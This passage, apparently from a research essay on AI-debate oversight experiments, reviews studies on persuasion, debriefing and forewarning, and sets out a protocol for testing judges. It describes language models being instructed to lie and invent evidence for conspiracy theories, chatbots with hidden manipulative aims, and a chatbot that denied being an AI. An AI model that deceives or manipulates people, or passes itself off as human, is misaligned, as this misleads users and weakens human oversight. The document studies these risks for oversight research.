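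*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) studied opinions on British political issues, on which often neither side is simply right. A month after people talked with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in their views remained.

None of these follow-ups measured how long a false belief lasts after an AI has deliberately planted it. False beliefs may fade faster than true ones. A person who has just abandoned a conspiracy theory will find support for her new view in most newspapers and reference works, while someone who has just adopted the theory will find it contradicted there. But she may also seek out people who agree with her, which could help the belief last. To measure this directly, researchers would have to plant a false belief and leave it uncorrected for weeks, which the duty to debrief exists to prevent.

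### An adviser with permission to lie

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study, with 2,724 Americans across three experiments. The study is closer to a consultancy than most persuasion research is.

Participants gave informed consent online, then described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model checked that they sounded unsure. The researchers kept only people whose confidence in the theory was between 25% and 75%, and randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it.

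Participants were told in the instructions that they would be talking with an AI assistant and that the conversation would end after ten of their messages. According to the paper, they learned only afterwards that the assistant might have misled them. The study is therefore another example of the silent omissions discussed earlier, and its lies were stronger than those in a typical debate experiment. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards largely removed and with instructions that explicitly allowed it to invent evidence and lie. MIT's ethics committee deemed the work exempt.

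In this experiment with 1,092 participants, belief in the theory rose by an average of 13.7 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour and ended 99% confident, writing that people needed to stand up to those in power.

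Participants who had talked with the dishonest AI then went through a correction in several steps:

1. They read a screen explaining that the AI might have given them false or misleading information and that the study was about AI persuasion, both true and false. It emphasised that some of the statements were incorrect.
2. They answered questions to confirm that they had understood this.
3. They entered a conversation with another instance of the AI. It had the full transcript of the earlier conversation, including the instructions given to the dishonest AI.
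4. This AI was under instructions to acknowledge what had happened without judging the participant, identify the specific false claims, and rebut them all in detail in its opening message. It was also supposed to offer ways of thinking critically about such claims in future.
5. Participants could reply up to ten times or leave after one message. They then rated their belief in the theory again.

Belief rose by 13.7 points and then fell by 17.7, and the paper reports a final level 5.8 points below where participants started. Those changes would leave belief 4.0 points below the start, so the final figure presumably comes from a separate estimate. In the second experiment, the standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points, and the correction lowered it by 14.6, to 3.2 points below the start.

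This is the best available evidence that researchers can correct what a dishonest AI adviser has just told someone. The correction was immediate, specific and detailed, which covers much of what earlier studies recommend. It also addressed what each participant had heard, which a printed debriefing sheet can't do.

### What the final rating leaves open

Costello and colleagues took the final rating immediately after the correction. Participants had just read that the AI might have lied, passed a test on that warning and received a rebuttal of the AI's claims. They knew the answer the researchers hoped for, and they'd had no time to forget the rebuttal. The drop in belief might last for months, as it did in the 2024 experiment on conspiracy believers, or part of the false belief might return, as the sleeper effect predicts. Another rating a month later would help show which happens.

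The average also tells a board little about the worst-affected participants. Imagine that 80 of 100 people finish 12 points below their starting belief and the other 20 finish 19 points above it. The average change is

$$\frac{80 \times (-12) + 20 \times 19}{100} = -5.8.$$

This example matches the reported average exactly, yet a fifth of the participants leave considerably more convinced of the conspiracy theory than when they arrived. Nothing suggests that the real results looked like this, but the average doesn't rule it out. Before the correction, 8% of the participants who talked with the dishonest AI had moved at least 40 points towards the theory. That is about 44 people if half of the 1,092 participants were in that group, and a board would want to know what each of them believed after the correction.

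After talking with the dishonest AI, participants also believed more strongly in conspiracy theories that had not come up in the conversation. Their trust in AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, more than it did among those whose AI had argued against the theory. They also thought the dishonest AI's arguments were stronger and more informative. The researchers took these measurements before the correction, and according to the published procedure, participants afterwards rated only the theory they had chosen. A participant might therefore give up the claim about chemical spraying but remain slightly more inclined to believe other conspiracy theories.

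The effect on trust in AI is harder to predict. Learning that the AI lied should reduce a participant's trust, but she learns the details from another AI that is polite, knowledgeable and apparently honest, which may restore her trust or even increase it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment (2025)* gives some reason for concern. People were 21 percentage points more accurate about specific items while an AI was helping them. But by the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items, measured immediately after they used the AI, had fallen by 15.3 points, mostly because they had become worse at recognising fake content. Trained judges who talk to a correcting AI after every session might similarly come to rely on it, which would make them worse judges.

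The correcting AI can also make mistakes. In the first experiment, it ran on the same modified model as the dishonest AI. When that model argued against conspiracy theories, an automated fact-checker gave 10% of its claims a score below 40 out of 100 for accuracy. If its corrections were about as accurate, it gave some participants new false claims in place of the old ones. Researchers could reduce this risk by using a better model and checking the corrections before participants read them, although checking is slow when every conversation is different.

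Misleading people with true statements, known as paltering, is harder to correct. In the third experiment, the researchers told both sides to use only accurate arguments. The AI that argued for the theory raised belief by only 4.8 points, partly because it sometimes refused or ended up arguing the other way. Most of the remaining persuasion came from paltering. Even in the first experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 13.4 points. An AI that corrects false claims one at a time has little to correct in such a conversation, so it has to supply the missing context instead.

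### Whether people change what they do

Changing a belief rating has no consequences for the participant, so it helps to look at choices that do. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book to receive after the study. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Among participants who used a chatbot instructed to push sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top.

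Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar instead. About a third kept it. The researchers then told participants the real purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again. Among those a chatbot had actively tried to persuade, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Among those who had used search, it fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance.

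Between 30% and 39% of participants in each group had kept the book at first, so a drop of 5 points means that roughly one in seven of them changed their minds, ignoring any who switched the other way. The rest kept a book that the chatbot had probably steered them towards, but this doesn't mean they were still deceived. The researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so they were as good as any others, and people can like a novel however they came to pick it. Participants could exchange the book only for a dollar, not for another book, so we can't tell how many would rather have chosen a different book.

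Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop as a reaction against manipulation. This is uncertain, because the share fell by the same 5 points in a group that had known from the beginning that the chatbot would promote some books. Researchers running judge experiments could adapt the study's method by letting a judge stake a small bonus on her answer before the debriefing and again a week later, which would give her a reason to report what she really believes.

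### Debriefing someone who has heard both sides

Debate has an ethical advantage over consultancy with a dishonest adviser because fewer judges should need correcting afterwards. A judge in a debate has already heard the honest debater argue for the right answer, whereas a judge with a dishonest adviser may first hear that case in the debriefing.

Judges who are fooled in a debate may be harder to correct, because they have already heard the rebuttal and rejected it. In 1,000 consultancies with a dishonest adviser, 400 judges would be fooled at the 40% rate that Michael and colleagues found with human advisers. If correction fails for one in ten of them, 40 remain mistaken. In 1,000 debates, 160 judges would choose wrongly at the 16% error rate from the same experiment. If correction fails for a quarter of them, debate also leaves 40 judges mistaken and has no advantage over consultancy.

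Nobody appears to have measured this failure rate for debate judges. It may be lower than a quarter, because a judge has more reason to believe the researchers, who know the answer and have no side to defend, than to believe the honest debater. The researchers should still do more than repeat the rebuttal that failed. The warehouse-fire experiment suggests giving the judge another explanation to replace the wrong one. The researchers could also have the dishonest debater explain how it misled the judge, since Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the original source.

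A judge can reach the right verdict and still leave with false beliefs. The conversations Costello and colleagues collected contained about 40 factual claims each. When the modified AI argued for a conspiracy theory, the fact-checker scored nearly 20% of its claims below 40 out of 100, or about eight per conversation. A debater might invent eight facts about a vaccine and lose the debate because its opponent refutes two of them. The judge correctly decides that the vaccine is safe, but she may still believe some of the other six, and researchers who record only her verdict can't tell whether she does.

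A judge who sees five debates like this one in a sitting hears about 40 false claims, and a debriefing that names every one would be so long that she might not read it. A vague debriefing would be quick but would probably fail to correct her false beliefs. The researchers could list the false claims in each debate and correct them before the next one starts, but this would teach the judge which tricks to expect. Khan and colleagues withheld feedback to limit this kind of learning.

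All of this assumes that the researchers have the right answer. If they don't, a persuasive debriefing does harm. Suppose a team runs 1,000 debates with an answer key that is wrong for 5% of them, that judges err in 16% of the rest, and that the correction persuades 90% of the people who read it. About 15 judges would keep a false belief because the correction failed to persuade them, and 45 would be left with one because the key was wrong. A more persuasive debriefing would shrink the first group but enlarge the second. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters doubted some of the official answers, which suggests that such errors are common enough to take seriously.

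The same problem can affect a carefully designed debriefing. To continue, participants in Clayton and colleagues' study had to click on statements affirming, among other things, that there is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese laboratory. Investigators have still not settled where the virus came from. Most experts reject the idea that someone engineered it, but a participant could easily take the statement to rule out an accidental leak as well. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that conspiracy theories aren't always false, and they let participants supply their own, but the correcting AI's instructions described every one as false.

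Developers ultimately want to use debate on questions that no supervisor can answer, and an experiment on such a question has no answer key. The researchers can tell a judge which side each debater had to defend, and that the assignment isn't evidence of who was right. They can also tell her if a debater invented a study or altered a quotation. But they can't tell her whether her conclusion is true, so if a debater has misled her about it, she will still be misled when she leaves the experiment.

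## Whether warning judges in advance changes the result

Warning judges before a debate may leave researchers with fewer false beliefs to correct afterwards. Informed consent usually calls for some warning anyway, since people can't agree to be misled without knowing it may happen. But the warning may change the result. Judges who expect someone to mislead them may read more slowly, ask for more evidence and reject claims they would otherwise have believed. If the supervisors who eventually rely on debate are less careful than these judges, the experiment will make debate look safer than it is.

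A warning can make a judge more suspicious without making her better at telling honest arguments from misleading ones. If it makes her reject every argument, she will get a perfect score in an experiment that shows her only misleading ones. To find out what a warning does, researchers have to include honest arguments and count how many of those the judge rejects.

### What debate judges would know anyway

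How much a warning distorts an experiment depends on what people would know in the real situation it models. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, study chatbots that steer users towards a hidden aim, such as selling them something. Part of their definition of manipulation is that the user has not agreed to the aim and has no reason to suspect it. A researcher who warned users about the aim would no longer be studying manipulation in this sense.

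Debate differs because a judge who hears two incompatible answers knows that at least one is wrong. A developer who used debate for supervision would presumably explain this when training the judges, so telling experimental judges the same thing makes the experiment more realistic. If a stronger warning helps, the developer can give it to the real supervisors too, which makes warned judges the right people to test.

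A warning also tilts a debate less than a consultancy, because a debate judge has reason to doubt both sides, while a consultancy judge has reason to doubt the only person she is talking to. Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, whose raters don't usually expect a model to have been told to deceive them. Warned judges may do better in consultancies than those raters would, in which case experiments understate how much debate helps.

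Some of the conflict remains because warned participants may still differ from real supervisors in what they expect. A supervisor may know that one debater is wrong without expecting its argument to be the most misleading of several thousand. She may also have heard the warning months ago, whereas a participant read it on the consent form ten minutes earlier. And an experimenter who assigns false answers to half the advisers has to tell participants those odds, which may be far from the odds a supervisor would face.

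### Forewarning and the habit of believing

Psychologists have studied warnings of this kind, which they call forewarning, since the 1960s. In a 1965 study, Jonathan Freedman and David Sears told teenagers they would hear a talk against letting teenagers drive. Those who learned this ten minutes ahead changed their minds less than those who learned it just before the talk. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo later found that people use the time to think of counterarguments.

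That explanation suggests that forewarning will help judges more when they already know something about the topic. A judge who knows something about vaccines can prepare objections to a false claim about them, while one who hasn't read the story under debate can only try to be careful.

Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined the forewarning experiments in two meta-analyses in 2003. Warnings generally reduced persuasion once people had heard the message. But people still waiting for it sometimes shifted their opinions towards it, particularly on subjects they cared little about, perhaps to avoid feeling gullible when they were persuaded later. Researchers who measure a judge's starting opinion after warning her could therefore get a slightly distorted baseline.

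Most of these experiments concerned opinions. Studies of misinformation about facts are closer to what a judge faces, and they also find that warnings give partial protection. Edith Greene, Marlene Flynn and Elizabeth Loftus reported in 1982 that people resisted misleading details about an event better if they were warned immediately before reading them. People warned at that point also read more slowly. In 2010 Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang tested warnings against the continued influence of retracted claims. A detailed explanation of the effect reduced it but did not eliminate it, and a general reminder that the media don't always check their facts reduced it even less. A consent form that says only that "some information may be inaccurate" resembles the general reminder.

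Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014) gives a reason to expect that a warning could matter a great deal. It holds that people ordinarily believe what others tell them without considering whether it might be a lie. They start to consider it only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive, a contradiction or a warning from a third party. In later experiments by Levine and David Clare, people who wrote down their thoughts about what a speaker had said rarely mentioned deception unless the researchers had raised it.

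According to this theory, a consent form that mentions lying stops judges from believing people by default, which may be the behavior the researchers want to observe. In a debate, though, judges have already stopped doing this because their task is to decide who is right.

People who know that someone may be lying can still miss the lie. In most lie-detection experiments, participants know that some of the statements are false. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled these experiments in 2006 and found that people correctly accepted 61% of true statements but correctly rejected only 47% of lies. These participants mostly had to judge strangers by how they spoke, and a judge who can ask for evidence has more information.

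### When the AI's aim is announced

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) randomly varied what people knew about an AI's intentions. They were investigating why conversations with an AI had weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories in earlier work. They recruited 1,290 American adults who believed in a conspiracy theory of their own choosing, and each exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4. In most conditions, participants read beforehand that the study was about how people and AI discuss complicated topics. One group also read that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was false. Another read that they would be debating the AI, with each side trying to persuade the other. The AI's instructions were the same in all three conditions shown in the table.

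| What participants read | People | Fall in belief (100-point scale) | Standardised fall | Difference from baseline, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: a conversation with an AI | 333 | 10.9 | 0.54 | — |
| The AI will try to change your mind | 132 | 9.1 | 0.46 | 1.8 points smaller (6.1 smaller to 2.5 larger) |
| You will be debating the AI | 131 | 11.9 | 0.59 | 0.7 points larger (3.6 smaller to 4.9 larger) |

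The last column adjusts for how strongly people believed at the start. Neither announcement measurably weakened the AI's influence, and Costello and colleagues estimate a probability of at least 97% that each condition kept at least half of the baseline effect. But they could reliably detect only a drop of at least six or seven points, more than half of that effect. A warning that cut the share of judges an adviser fools from 40% to 25% would matter greatly to a developer, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a reduction on that scale.

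The warnings were also mild. Immediately after the announcement, both groups still read that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". The announcement also warned them about persuasion, not lying. People know that a doctor who urges them to stop smoking is trying to persuade them, but that gives them little reason to doubt what she says about cancer.

Most importantly, the AI was arguing against conspiracy theories, so its case was largely true. A person on her guard who examines an argument closely may find that it holds up if it is true, but may find the flaw if it is false. The experiment therefore can't show that false arguments survive a warning as well as true ones.

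Another of its conditions gives some reason to worry that they might. When the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Participants whose belief had fallen also mostly attributed the change to the AI's facts and logic. If people are persuaded mostly by evidence, a warning that leaves the evidence in place should change little. A dishonest AI can invent evidence that looks just as good, as the AI with permission to lie did when it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.7 points. Participants in that experiment were not warned. Repeating it with a warning for half of them would test the question directly, though the false beliefs could do harm.

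A much smaller experiment found a large effect from a different announcement, that an AI was involved. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) turned written debates into audio, with similar voices for both speakers, and played them to three groups of five listeners. Listeners who didn't know that an AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time. The figure was 34% among those who knew that at least one speaker was an AI but not which, and 35% among those who knew which. Knowing only that an AI was involved apparently made people as critical as knowing which speakers were AIs.

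Each group had five people, so one or two who changed their minds easily could account for much of the gap. The announcement was also about AI rather than deception, and the listeners did not have to find a correct answer. If the effect is real, judges in experiments that conceal whether a debater is a machine would be easier to sway than supervisors who know they are listening to AI systems.

### Warned and still misled

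In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments that come closer to consultancy. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, rated their confidence, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In most conditions the adviser was a language model that was told which answer to argue for and explicitly allowed to give false information. Over the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often participants adopted its answer in the fifth.

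The consent form stated that the study needed some deception and that a full debriefing would follow. The instructions also warned, "The advisor may not always be correct", and told participants to think critically. They did not mention that the adviser would have to argue for an assigned answer.

In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. An adviser that had been right four times persuaded 95% of them in the fifth conversation, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, participants received no feedback, and the adviser persuaded 90% of them after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones.

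These figures are high partly because the last conversation concerned a question on which the participant had been unsure. The third experiment made things harder for the adviser. The last question was now one that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues also randomly decided who received feedback. These were the results for participants who had full conversations:

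| Adviser's record | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that fewer than 3% of participants would have switched to the wrong answer through inconsistent answering alone. Nearly half of those who talked to a consistently wrong adviser and received no feedback gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

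This is strong evidence against the fear that nobody will fall for a misleading argument after reading a consent form that mentions deception. Because every participant read the form, the result doesn't show how much it protected them. Without the warnings, the 48% might have been 50% or 80%.

Feedback worked like a much more specific warning. It showed participants that this adviser had just been wrong, whereas a general caution left them to work out for themselves when to apply it. Feedback cut the adviser's success rate from 48% to 21%. It can also protect participants, which is a separate reason to give it. Trust in AI advisers mostly started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, participants who disagreed with an AI adviser in their first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser.

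That experiment also complicates the finding about disclosure of AI. The researchers called every adviser "an advisor", but 94% of the participants who had talked to the AI identified it correctly afterwards. They had followed its advice more often than other participants followed a person's. Knowing or guessing that the adviser was a machine wasn't enough to make them wary. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign who knew, and some participants may have worked it out only when the survey asked.

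The pooled results also fit the idea that a warning helps only judges who have something to check an argument against. When participants began 90% confident, AI advisers were about 17 percentage points more successful when arguing for true answers than for false ones. When participants began 50% confident, the difference was about one point. A judge in a debate about a story she hasn't read usually starts near 50%, although the opposing debater can do some of the checking for her.

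Participants were poor at recognising why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those whose adviser had been wrong four times rated accidental error (5.7 out of 7) almost as likely as an instruction to mislead (5.9). Telling judges that an adviser "may have been told to defend a false answer" therefore tells them something they probably wouldn't work out alone. Researchers ought to include this warning when they ask judges to consent to adversarial tests, but the four experiments don't show whether it would change the verdicts.

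### When participants agree to be misled

Authorised deception might resolve the conflict in studies that must conceal something. Participants agree to be misled without learning how, so they can't prepare for the particular deception. But the method works only if agreeing to it doesn't put them on guard.

Andrea Martin and Joel Katz tested the effect of such a warning in a 2010 placebo study. They told volunteers that an inactive treatment would relieve experimentally induced pain. Some had signed an ordinary consent form, while others had signed one disclosing that the study involved deception. The placebo effect was about the same size in both groups. This is encouraging, because a placebo works by making people believe what the experimenter tells them, and the disclosure might well have undermined that belief. But evaluating an argument is different from feeling less pain. A judge spends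 the whole session deciding whom to believe, and so may find the warning harder to forget than a volunteer receiving a treatment would.

Shen and colleagues also describe their study of hidden incentives as authorised deception. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask a chatbot for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some groups the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. People in those groups had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

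The paper's consent text only partly supports the description. It says that "we will not describe all study details up front" and that some content may involve mildly persuasive language. Participants therefore agree to some details being withheld, but they aren't told that the researchers will mislead them or that the assistant may work against their interests. The federal exemption might accept this wording, since it also covers people who agree to be "unaware of" a study's purposes, but the agreement is weaker than "authorised deception" implies. The study also had no comparison group given an ordinary or more explicit consent form, so we can't tell from its results whether a franker form would have reduced the chatbot's influence.

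No study seems to have directly tested whether warning judges changes the result. Researchers could run one on short stories, where a lasting false belief would harm nobody. All the judges would talk to advisers who might be dishonest. One group would agree beforehand to unspecified deception, and the other would learn exactly what the adviser might do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% fooled to 30%, the researchers would need about 360 judges with a dishonest adviser in each group. They would also have to record how many people refuse each consent form, because the groups will differ from the start if the more explicit form drives away the most trusting or the most anxious people.

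### What the stated odds do to a judge

Even an honest warning can change the result if it tells judges how often arguments are false. Researchers usually make half the arguments false because this gives them the most information from each session. Judges who are told this should be much more suspicious than supervisors who meet a misleading argument once in 20 cases.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty, shows how large the difference could be. Suppose each argument leaves the judge with some level of suspicion *x*. Suspicion averages 0 for honest arguments and 2 for attacks, which are arguments chosen to mislead her. For both kinds, it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, here 2, is the judge's sensitivity.

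The two curves overlap, so she needs a threshold above which she rejects an argument. Let *p* be the share of arguments that are attacks. If accepting an attack is exactly as bad as rejecting an honest argument, she should reject whenever an attack is the more likely explanation for her suspicion. At suspicion *x*, the attack curve is $e^{2x-2}$ times as high as the honest curve. She should therefore reject when

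$$p\,e^{2x-2} > 1-p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad x > 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

When half the arguments are attacks, the logarithm is zero and the threshold is 1. This is one standard deviation below the average attack, so the judge catches 84% of attacks. When 5% are attacks, honest arguments outnumber them 19 to 1. Half the logarithm of 19 is 1.47, so the threshold rises to 2.47. This is above the average attack, so the judge catches only 32%.

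The judge isn't careless to use a higher threshold, because it reduces her total mistakes. Out of 1,000 arguments, 50 of which are attacks, she misses 34 attacks and wrongly rejects about six honest arguments, for a total of about 40 mistakes. If she kept the lower threshold, she would miss only eight attacks but wrongly reject about 151 honest arguments, for a total of about 159.

The drop is steeper for attacks that are harder to recognise:

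| Sensitivity | Share of attacks | Attacks caught | Honest arguments rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.7% | 0.03% |

At a sensitivity of 1, an ideal judge who expects few attacks catches almost none of them. People are much less sensitive than this to ordinary lies, since Bond and DePaulo's averages imply a value of about 0.2. Experiments in which an attack is as likely as not will therefore exaggerate judges' vigilance most for well-disguised attacks, which are the ones that matter for the worst case.

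People miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

Debates with randomly assigned answers avoid part of this problem. The judge chooses between two debaters, and the chance that the first one is right stays at 50% no matter how rarely the other uses a well-chosen trick. The problem returns if one side is nearly always right, as might happen when a capable system proposes an answer and a second system has to find fault with it.

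Researchers can keep the odds realistic without deceiving judges by making attacks rare and telling them so, but this requires many more trials. Estimating a catch rate of 32% to within ten percentage points either way takes about 84 attacks. If half the trials contain an attack, that requires 168 trials, or 42 hours at 15 minutes each. If 5% contain one, it requires 1,680 trials and 420 hours. If only one in a thousand did, it would require 84,000 trials and 21,000 hours.

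Researchers would need far fewer trials if they made half the arguments attacks and told judges that only 5% were. An ideal judge who believed this would catch 32% of the attacks, just as she would if they really were that rare, and the researchers would have their estimate after 168 trials. But stating false odds is experimenter deception, and it harms the judge directly. In 100 trials with 50 attacks, she would miss 34 attacks, compared with eight if she knew the true odds. The 26 additional misses come from trusting the researchers, and if she learns of the deception, she has reason to doubt the odds she is given in the next study.

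Researchers could instead tell judges that they won't disclose the odds. This is honest, but judges will then guess, and some will guess 50% because they know they are in an experiment. Asking each judge for her guess afterwards would at least show how far it was from the rate the researchers wanted to imitate.

Researchers could also use payment to change judges' thresholds without lying to them. The ideal threshold depends on the odds multiplied by the relative cost of the two mistakes. If researchers honestly announced even odds but deducted 19 times as much for rejecting an honest argument as for accepting an attack, the ideal judge would again set her threshold at 2.47 and catch 32% of attacks, after 168 trials. Real people generally adjust less than the theory recommends, and payments can't reproduce the inattention that sets in after hundreds of honest arguments. Researchers would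 have to check this method against at least one group of judges for whom attacks really are rare before relying on it.

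## Experimental designs that need little or no deception

Most of the ethical difficulties discussed so far depend on the debate's subject and on what researchers tell the judge, both of which researchers control. If they choose a subject that nobody will act on and describe the study accurately, few objections remain. But each of these choices makes the experiment less like real supervision, some more than others.

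### Stories and images

Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both used a hidden-passage reading task, in which the debaters can read a short story but the judge can't. The task relies on false beliefs about the story being harmless if they persist after the experiment. The judge knows that the debaters have the story and she doesn't, so nobody has to lie to keep the answer from her. She sees only the debaters' arguments and short quotations. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a round of debate could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

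Judges also start with almost no opinion. Their initial confidence in either answer was between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates. This makes false claims easier to correct, since judges have no earlier belief that supports them. Researchers can also correct a false claim by showing the judge the story.

An earlier version, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), gave judges the whole passage, but only for 90 seconds. In one question, judges had to choose what showed that a character called Si was humble, and the wrong answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. Limiting judges' time deceives them no more than hiding the text does, but a judge who happens to skim the right paragraph doesn't need the debate.

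Stories also make it easier to get the answer key right. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly and fewer than half of the hurried readers did. After further checks and a limit of one question per story, they had 200 questions for human judges. That is enough for one large experiment, but a team that reuses its judges will soon run out of questions.

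The single-pixel image game, which Irving and Askell describe in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, hides a picture, rather than a text, from the judge. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them has to lie about which it is. They argue in front of the judge and draw rectangles on the picture to show where things are, but the judge sees only the rectangles. At the end, each debater reveals one pixel, which is the only evidence that can't be a lie.

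In one example, the honest debater marks a dog's long, floppy ear. The liar marks part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. The honest debater replies that the cat's head would then be in an area that shows only brick. Each exchange narrows the disagreement to a smaller area, until a single pixel can expose the lie. The honest side usually won in informal play. However, a judge can spoil the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent details that quickly.

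Irving and Askell call the game "quite unrealistic" and see no obvious way to study bias with it. The reading task is closer to real argument, but Khan and colleagues point out that without checked quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge could not find out. Story experiments therefore test resistance to paltering (misleading people with true statements) better than resistance to invented evidence. Invented evidence is harder to rule out when the subject is medicine or politics.

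### What judges know during the session

Researchers do not deceive judges if they disclose the adversary, the true odds and any selection of arguments for persuasiveness. Judges may then be warier than ordinary supervisors, but this is less of a drawback in a debate than in a consultancy.

Showing judges the right answer after each debate stops false beliefs from accumulating over a session, but it also trains the judges. Michael and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to approach the point where neither judges nor debaters could do better by changing tactics. They acknowledge that developers who use debate may have no answers to show, so judges who get feedback may be better prepared than real supervisors.

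Researchers can measure this effect by randomizing the order of the debates and comparing early verdicts with late ones. In a study with 200 judges, each judge's first debate alone provides 200 verdicts from people who have had no feedback.

### Who judges

People who judge debates professionally can give more informed consent than strangers recruited for an afternoon. They are familiar with misleading arguments, and some have written them. They can agree to face such arguments much as a bank agrees to let a security firm try to break into its systems. Their consent is only meaningful if they can refuse an assignment without risking their job.

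The results then describe a select group. Khan and colleagues chose their judges by how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. Irving and Askell see no problem with selection in principle, since a developer is free to choose and train its supervisors. But the results would apply only if the developer selected its supervisors in the same way. The developer should also look for skill at judging, which is different from knowledge of the subject. Irving and Askell cite evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

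Other people may need protection from the subject itself. Someone whose father died of COVID-19 could find a false argument about the disease painful even if she knows it is false. Excluding people like her would prevent that, but theirs may be the judgement researchers most want to understand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes surveying 650 people to find 68 judges, because the researchers wanted to study strong beliefs rather than screen them out.

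Screening can also be intrusive if it makes people explain why a subject upsets them. For stories, researchers can list themes such as war or suicide and let judges cross out any they would rather avoid, without giving a reason.

### Finding problems early

Starting with a small group limits how many people a design mistake can harm, but it gives only weak evidence of safety. If none of 20 judges reports distress, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that none of the 20 would be affected. Researchers should write down their stopping rule before they begin, since they will be reluctant to abandon a study they have already paid for.

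Researchers can pilot the debriefing to check that it corrects false beliefs before they use it on every participant. The pilot also has to mislead some people, so it should use harmless questions. However, a debriefing that works on those questions may not work on a political claim.

Researchers can use a follow-up survey some weeks later to find false beliefs that participants kept or returned to after the correction, and to correct them again. Sending it requires keeping contact details, which makes it harder to protect participants' anonymity, and some people won't reply. Repeating a false answer in the survey may also make it more familiar, so the survey should end with the correct answers.

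### Revealing the design in stages

Researchers who withhold information until the end of a study have to decide how to reveal it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk with a chatbot called Day over several weeks. Participants learned from the consent form that Day was an AI that mimics human behaviour and that other people might analyse their conversations. They were not told that Day had a strategy, which was either to pursue each topic persistently or to keep changing topics. The researchers had also instructed Day to present itself as a person. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI.

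Each participant then had an interview of about 40 minutes. For the first 20, they reread their own conversations and marked whatever struck them, without any new information. They then spent ten minutes reading anonymous extracts from other people's conversations. The researchers showed them Day's private notes only after this. The notes included a profile of the participant and goals for each conversation. A full debriefing followed, in which participants could withdraw their data or keep a copy.

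The order matters because people who know about a strategy can't easily recall what they thought before they knew. But it meant that participants confided in Day about subjects such as bullying and a mother's cancer without knowing what it was trying to do. After the reveal, some felt more in control and others felt disenchanted. Day's claim to be human resembles a debater's lie, since the consent form had told participants that it was an AI. The researchers themselves withheld the strategy, and they explained it too late for participants to consider it when deciding what to confide.

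A judge experiment can use the same order while concealing much less. Researchers can tell judges at the start that some of the false arguments were selected for persuasiveness, and withhold only which arguments those are. After the last debate, each judge guesses which arguments were selected. She then sees how other judges voted in the debates she got wrong, which may keep her from concluding that she is unusually gullible. Finally, the researchers tell her which arguments they selected and how they chose them.

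### A worked protocol

Suppose a team wants to know how much harder judging becomes when the researchers optimise the false side. The numbers here are illustrative. The team recruits 200 adults, and each judges ten debates, all about different stories. Every debate has one false side, so the judges read 2,000 false cases in total.

In half of the debates, a language model writes 16 versions of each speech for the false side, and the team uses the one another model rates most persuasive. This gives 1,000 optimised exposures, five per judge, in random order. Ten judges see each of the 200 questions, five of them with the optimised false side. The honest side always gets a single version, so this is a harsher test than a debate between equals. Both sides have the same word limit, so the selected speeches don't stand out for their length.

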